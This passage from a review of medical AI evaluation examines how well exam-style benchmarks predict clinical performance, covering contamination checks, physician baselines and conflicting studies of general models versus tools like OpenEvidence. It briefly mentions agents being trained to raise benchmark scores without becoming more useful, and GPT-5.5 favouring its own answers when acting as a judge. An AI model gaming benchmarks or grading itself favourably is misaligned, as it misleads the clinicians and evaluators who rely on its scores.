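| Boston emergency patients | 2 internists | Same notes as the model, but not the doctors' usual setting |
| EDBench-CP | 4 emergency physicians in Hangzhou | Machine-translated American records |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | Unlimited time and web access |

The two-hour limit on mARC-QA works out to 72 seconds per question. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked the doctors to finish as many cases as they could, which may have encouraged them to hurry. Each doctor completed 36 cases on average.

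The test format can also put doctors at a disadvantage. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in June 2026 commented on a new study of Google's AMIE, in which models and doctors talked to scripted patient actors by text. Doctors don't normally work that way, and a text chat removes what they would learn from seeing and examining the patient. The same expert discussed MIRA, a medical AI agent tested on real historical records. Its lead over doctors in diagnostic accuracy came mostly from conditions with clear test results, so a different mix of patients could have produced a smaller one.

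Nori's team asks whether a model should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team, since no single doctor could master every case in their benchmark. The right baseline depends on who would treat the patient without the model. For a rural clinic with one generalist, an individual generalist is a sensible baseline, though that doctor would still have a search engine and a phone. In a large hospital, the patient would see specialists, so beating a generalist who can't look anything up is weak evidence that the model would improve care. Researchers who don't know where a model will be used could report two baselines, one for generalists with their usual tools and one for specialists.

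### Checking for leaks

A model's training data may include the test cases. The usual check is to compare its scores on cases published before and after its training data ends. Nori and colleagues kept their 56 newest cases hidden until they had settled on a method, and their system did about as well on those cases as on the 248 older ones.

This check is imprecise when there are few new cases. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, o1-preview did 6.3 points better on the older puzzle cases than on the 34 newer ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +23, so memory could have added as much as 20 points. The newer cases could also be harder or easier than the older ones, so even a clear drop wouldn't prove memorization.

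Companies also argue about leaks when a comparison goes against them. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models beat specialist medical tools. OpenEvidence, maker of one of the specialist tools, replied that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because of contamination. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but using new, unpublished cases would have weakened the contamination objection.

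Information can also leak within a case. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a test for recognizing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the record shows that the patient already received antibiotics, the model can infer what the doctors suspected. Similarly, a note that the woman has started an anticoagulant would reveal the suspected clot. To prevent this, the NPCBench team limited each case to what doctors knew at the time of the decision and removed later treatments and outcomes. Someone has to read each record to find these leaks, because the publication date doesn't help.

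### Two sets of recommendations from 2026

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (*PLOS Medicine*, 2026), Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues recommend grading the whole path to a decision. They want benchmarks to measure whether each action is sensible when the agent takes it, and whether the agent avoids unsafe steps and unnecessary tests and costs. A correct diagnosis after needless scans would score lower than the same diagnosis after an efficient workup.

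The article also recommends replacing the single reference answer with a range of acceptable practice, which panels from several specialties would set and update as the evidence changes. For the woman with the ulcer, the range might include both waiting for the scan and giving one dose under close observation, but not giving the drug without asking about bleeding. The article warns that developers could train agents to raise their benchmark scores without making them more useful. It also says that a system that acts by itself should face stricter tests than one that advises a doctor.

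*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a *Nature Medicine* article by Goh and colleagues, discusses how to test systems that might surpass doctors. According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), the article describes current benchmarks as inadequate and recommends standardized tests, based on clinical tasks and as complex as real care, before hospitals deploy such systems. Standard tests would make results easier to compare, because each team now chooses its own judge and physician baseline.

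Both proposals would require more expert time per case. Suppose a panel has time to agree on either the diagnosis for 300 patients or the full range of acceptable care for 30. At a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points with 300 patients and 14 points with 30. A benchmark that grades the whole path would therefore need far more expert time than current ones, or it could detect only large differences between models.

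## How well test scores predict performance on clinical work

A hospital choosing between two models wants to know whether the one with the higher test score will also do better with its patients. Researchers can check this by ranking several models on both a test and a set of clinical tasks, then calculating the rank correlation. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on emergency patients can't provide this figure because it tested only two models.

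### Checking exam questions against patient records

Alaa and colleagues argue that every benchmark should be checked for how well its scores predict performance on clinical work, as licensing exams already are. For example, researchers have compared doctors' USMLE scores with their later professional success.

To show that it can be done, the team checked MedQA against the records of a large academic medical centre. For each question, they took the correct answer, usually a drug or a diagnosis, and searched for ten doctors' notes that listed it under "Assessment and Plan". For the clot question, they would look for the notes of ten patients whose doctors had written "pulmonary embolism" there. The models then had to reach the same decision from the real notes.

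The first three columns come from the paper. The last is calculated from them, assuming the overall figure counts all the matched patients equally, and is accurate to within a few points.

| Model | MedQA | All matched patients | Patients matched to questions it got right | Patients matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
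| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Llama 3 ranked second from last on MedQA and first on real patients. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero, lower than the "modest correlation" Alaa and colleagues describe. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, but excluding it raises the correlation only to about 0.1. With only seven models, the true correlation could still be strongly positive or strongly negative.

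Alaa and colleagues put more weight on the third column, noting that it is only a little higher than the second, and conclude that a correct benchmark answer does not strongly predict a correct decision about a similar patient. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. PMY MedLlama was right about 45% of the patients matched to questions it had answered correctly and about 9% of the others. So, at least for most of these models, a correct answer helps predict how the same model will handle the same topic. Some of the difference between those columns probably arises because certain conditions are easier to recognize both on paper and in a hospital.

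The matching is crude. If the answer to a question is an anticoagulant, the ten patients may be taking it for a different reason than the patient in the question. The method also assumes the doctor's decision was correct. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and suggest that clinicians help define when a patient matches a question.

The team also found that MedQA focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than real notes do, and that a real note mentions many more medical concepts than a vignette. Every model's score fell when the team added more answer options, which is consistent with the changed-option experiments.

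In the longer term, they propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the resulting validity scores. Patient data would stay in the hospital, and researchers could rank benchmarks as they now rank models. The whole team works at universities, and the paper lists no link to a model developer.

### Pooling 168 studies

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, looked for the same relationship in published work. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies that had each tested at least three models on a medical task, and compared them with the models' scores on 15 benchmarks. MedQA was the best predictor, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. The correlation depended heavily on the type of task:

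| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management, including long-term care | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from records | 0.28 | 13 |

Kim and Yoon describe these results as real-world clinical performance, which somewhat overstates them. Two-thirds of the 702 evaluations were multiple-choice, and 16% used questions from specialist board exams. MedQA predicted the board exam results best, at 0.76, compared with 0.54 for clinical vignettes. The overall 0.59 therefore partly reflects how well one exam predicts another.

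Medical knowledge may also explain less of the correlation than it seems to. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, correlated with the clinical results at 0.54, and scores on the programming test HumanEval correlated at 0.52. The simplest explanation is that generally stronger models do better at most tasks, including medical ones. More than half of the evaluations were of GPT models, and GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on nearly any task.

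The individual figures are rough because studies compared an average of only 3.6 models per task. With three models, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them statistically from the others. The literature search ended in January 2025, and the data include no reasoning models.

### Why the correlation shrinks near the ceiling

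The 0.59 figure comes from a period when models' MedQA scores varied widely. It would be much lower among today's leading models, even if medical knowledge mattered just as much, because their MedQA scores are too similar to explain much of the difference in their clinical performance. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

There is a standard formula for it. Let r be the correlation across all models, and let u be the spread of scores (their standard deviation) in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group. The correlation within the narrower group is then

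r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose MedQA scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across all models. Among models good enough for a hospital to consider, it might be 3 points, which would make u 0.25 and reduce a correlation of 0.59 to 0.18. Among the very best models it might be 1 point, which would reduce the same correlation to 0.06. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every level, so these figures are only a guide.

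Random error in the scores lowers the correlation further, because most of the gaps between the leading models are smaller than MedQA's margin of error. A study that found no correlation among these models would therefore be very weak evidence about whether exam knowledge is useful.

### Ninety-two on exams and forty-five on records

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from real text written by hospitals and patients. Its tasks cover nine languages, with 68 drawn from health records or case reports and 19 from online consultations. They include predicting a diagnosis, picking out the symptoms in a note, summarizing a record and assigning billing codes. The team tested 95 models on all 87 tasks.

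Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* contains the most widely repeated comparison, reporting that the best model scored 92 on medical exams and 44.8% on BRIDGE. Those figures belong to two different models. According to the preprint, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on USMLE questions in an earlier study and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. The error hardly changes the size of the gap.

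Subtracting one number from the other is a bigger problem. The exam score is a percentage of correct answers. The BRIDGE score is an average of different measures for different tasks, and Wu and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. The best score any model reached without worked examples varied enormously by type of task:

| Type of task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
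| Classifying a text | 70.9 |
| Picking out medical terms | 49.4 |
| Summarizing | 34.7 |
| Answering questions in writing | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

A summary can be accurate and useful without closely matching the reference summary, so 100 may not be a realistic target for the summarization task. No doctors took the test, so their average score is unknown. Some of the gap also reflects unfamiliar instructions. When the prompt included five randomly chosen examples of each task, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, although its medical knowledge was the same.

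BRIDGE's comparisons of related models offer better evidence about exam scores. Developers often make a medical model by training a general one further on exam-style questions and research papers. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 20.2 on BRIDGE, while the original scored 29.0. Most medical models did worse than comparable general ones, and Wu and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow range of medical questions made them less adaptable. MedGemma 27B was an exception, scoring slightly higher than the general model it came from. Public bodies, a scholarship fund and the hospital's research institute funded the study, and the declared interests include no maker of the tested models.

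### The same patient in two formats

*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) compared exam format with open answers more directly. Its benchmark has 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, each chosen because it contains something likely to mislead a model that relies on familiar patterns. Seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, passed only 21% of the time. Six of the scenarios appeared as both a multiple-choice and an open question, with the same patient and scans, which gives 42 pairs of results across the seven systems.

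The systems passed 8 of the 42 in multiple-choice form and 12 in open form, but only 2 in both. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 2.3 passes in both (8 × 12 / 42). On these cases, passing the multiple-choice version did not predict passing the open one.

That is a striking result from a very small sample. One scenario, a worn spine, accounts for 6 of the 16 pairs where the verdicts differed. Each system answered each version once, so some verdicts might have changed if the team had asked again. The cases were also chosen to be hard, and exam questions might predict performance on ordinary cases better. One of the three authors works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases.

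### Ranking models on everyday hospital tasks

For *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), a team at Stanford worked with 29 clinicians to divide medical work into 121 tasks, from planning treatment to scheduling staff. The team then assembled 37 benchmarks to cover these tasks, including MedQA, and tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on them.

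DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini performed best overall, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with other models. They were also among the leaders on both exam-style questions and clinical notes, but the order of the other models differed between the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the leaders on notes, while GPT-4o, which did well on exam-style questions, was not. The team concludes that traditional questions don't fully capture the differences between models. These results fit that conclusion, though nine models are too few for a strong test.

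The article also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general AI leaderboards to the 44th on medical tasks. The drop is less dramatic than it sounds because the 44th percentile matches sixth place among nine fairly strong models. If the general leaderboards included many weak models, Gemini's percentile would have dropped even if it had kept its place relative to the other eight.

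Three language models graded the open answers. On 56 of those answers, their grades agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which mainly shows that clinicians disagree a lot. According to Stanford HAI, the MedHELM team included researchers from Microsoft's health division. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, whose o3-mini tied for first, though with a Chinese competitor's model.

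### Training on records

Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, found that exam scores and clinical performance don't always improve together during training, which suggests that they don't measure the same ability. Osler is a pair of small decision models, like the ones Freyer and colleagues tested, intended for hospital paperwork such as checking whether a discharge summary supports a recorded diagnosis.

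In an early version of Balachandran's model, adding hospital records to the training data raised accuracy on record-based tasks from 55.5% to 79.5%. But its accuracy on a panel of seven general medical question sets was 4.2 points below that of the model Balachandran had started from. Across the early versions, the loss was usually 2 to 4 points. Scores on MedQA and MedMCQA, which Balachandran scored separately, barely changed, so testing only on the two most popular exam benchmarks would have missed the loss.

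The trade-off turned out to be avoidable. The final training method limited the influence of long hospital notes and penalized the model for drifting away from its original answers. It produced these results for the larger model:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seven general question sets | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| MedQA and MedMCQA | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Clinical documents | 73.5% | 90.2% |
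| Hospital record tasks | 63.0% | 77.3% |

The two versions tied on exam scores, although one was 14 to 17 points better on records. Among the 12 models in the study that Balachandran didn't train, exam scores predicted performance on records fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 between exam accuracy and accuracy on documents and records. Adding the two Osler models lowers the correlation to 0.64, so exam scores were less predictive once the comparison included a model trained specifically for records.

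Balachandran designed both the benchmark and the models that came first and third on it. Much of the training data came from the same hospital database as some of the test questions, though from earlier years and different patients. The gain could be smaller at another hospital.

### General models against tools built for doctors

Two studies from 2026 compared the answers that general models and specialized medical tools give doctors, and they reached opposite conclusions. The first, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), came out as an early version in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on MedQA, on HealthBench and on 100 real questions from doctors. The team added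 the real questions after reviewers criticized the first version, which one reviewer said had "fundamental flaws" (*Peer Review File*). OpenEvidence, which makes one of the specialized tools, disputed the comparison.

The second study, by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, introduced a set of questions called Real-POCQi. Its main features differ from the first study's in almost every respect:

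| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialized tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Real questions | 100, from an institution's ChatGPT system | 620, from doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched by specialty |
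| Method | Scored each answer separately | Chose the better of two answers |
| Better answers | General models | OpenEvidence |

The second study's main measure is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. MedQA scores could hardly have predicted the wide gap between GPT-5.5 and the other two general models, since the top models from these companies score about the same on MedQA.

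In each study, the real questions came from the same kind of system that won. Doctors may take different questions to ChatGPT and to OpenEvidence, and each product may be best at the questions it usually gets. This can't fully explain the results, because the two studies also disagree about HealthBench. Physicians in Feng's study compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and also preferred OpenEvidence on those, by 14.1 points for accuracy.

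In the first study, language models graded the HealthBench answers, so the choice of judge could explain the reversal. Feng and colleagues tested this by having three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' (−0.20). But the model judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so replacing physicians with models probably doesn't explain the reversal. Scoring an answer against a rubric may reward different qualities than choosing between two answers. Length also mattered, as every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

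OpenEvidence's part in the second study is a serious weakness. The company supplied the questions, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians and only 149 (1.2%) finished, and those who replied may have liked such tools more than most physicians do. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and the preference was weaker but still present among those who didn't. In the study's favour, the authors don't work for the company, they fixed the analysis in advance, and they published the questions, answers and ratings.

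The first study also has a disputed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence says the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and Spichak reports that the company demanded a retraction. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. The easiest way to find out why the two studies' results differ would be to put the first study's 100 real questions to the second study's physicians, but nobody outside the team can do that because the questions aren't public.

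### People using a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people use a model, whereas the studies above put questions to the model directly. The researchers gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, 2026). Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source.

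| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues report that neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this result. The researchers read 30 of the participants' conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong replies (Nature Asia, 2026).

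Even if a model scores well on tests, people who use it may often fail to identify the right condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives the model enough information 70% of the time, the model then suggests the right condition 95% of the time, and the person picks it out from the other suggestions 50% of the time. All three happen about 33% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5). A model that always suggested the right condition at the second step would raise this only to 35%. If the real numbers are similar, a better exam score would have almost no effect, while a model that asked better questions or gave a clearer recommendation could help a great deal.

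Interactive benchmarks can also miss problems that arise with real patients. The simulated patient in a test like KlinikeBench answers what the model asks and doesn't forget the answer or misread the reply. The test therefore won't show how the model copes if a new mother's husband is typing for her, or if she doesn't think a sore calf is worth mentioning.

The trial's participants acted out a written scenario. Someone with a real headache might describe it better and read the reply more carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones ask more follow-up questions. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* lists support for one author from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies and doesn't make any of the models.

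### Evidence from patient outcomes

The studies so far measure models' answers, not whether patients are healthier when their doctors use a model. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about patients' health. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak in July 2026 that there is "insufficient evidence to claim that any of these systems will lead to improvements" for patients. Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on Brodeur's study, thinks improving patients' health is the wrong standard for OpenEvidence and UpToDate. He regards them as reference works, and nobody expects a reference work to affect patient outcomes by itself.

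A randomized trial could show whether one model improves clinical work by assigning some doctors to work with it and others without it. Using trials to check whether benchmark scores predict clinical performance would be much harder, because a correlation needs many models and a trial usually tests one or two. Models also change faster than trials finish. Within days of *Nature Medicine* publishing the comparison of tools, the physicians in Feng's study were judging newer versions of two of the three general models in that comparison.

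Trials can get results sooner by measuring what doctors do instead of counting complications. For patients like the woman with the suspected clot, researchers could record whether the doctor asked about bleeding before starting the anticoagulant. Suppose doctors ask 70% of the time without the model and 85% with it. A trial with about 120 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with more than 1,000 in the earlier example about serious complications. The trial would need more patients if a few doctors treated most of them, since one doctor tends to ask the same questions every time.
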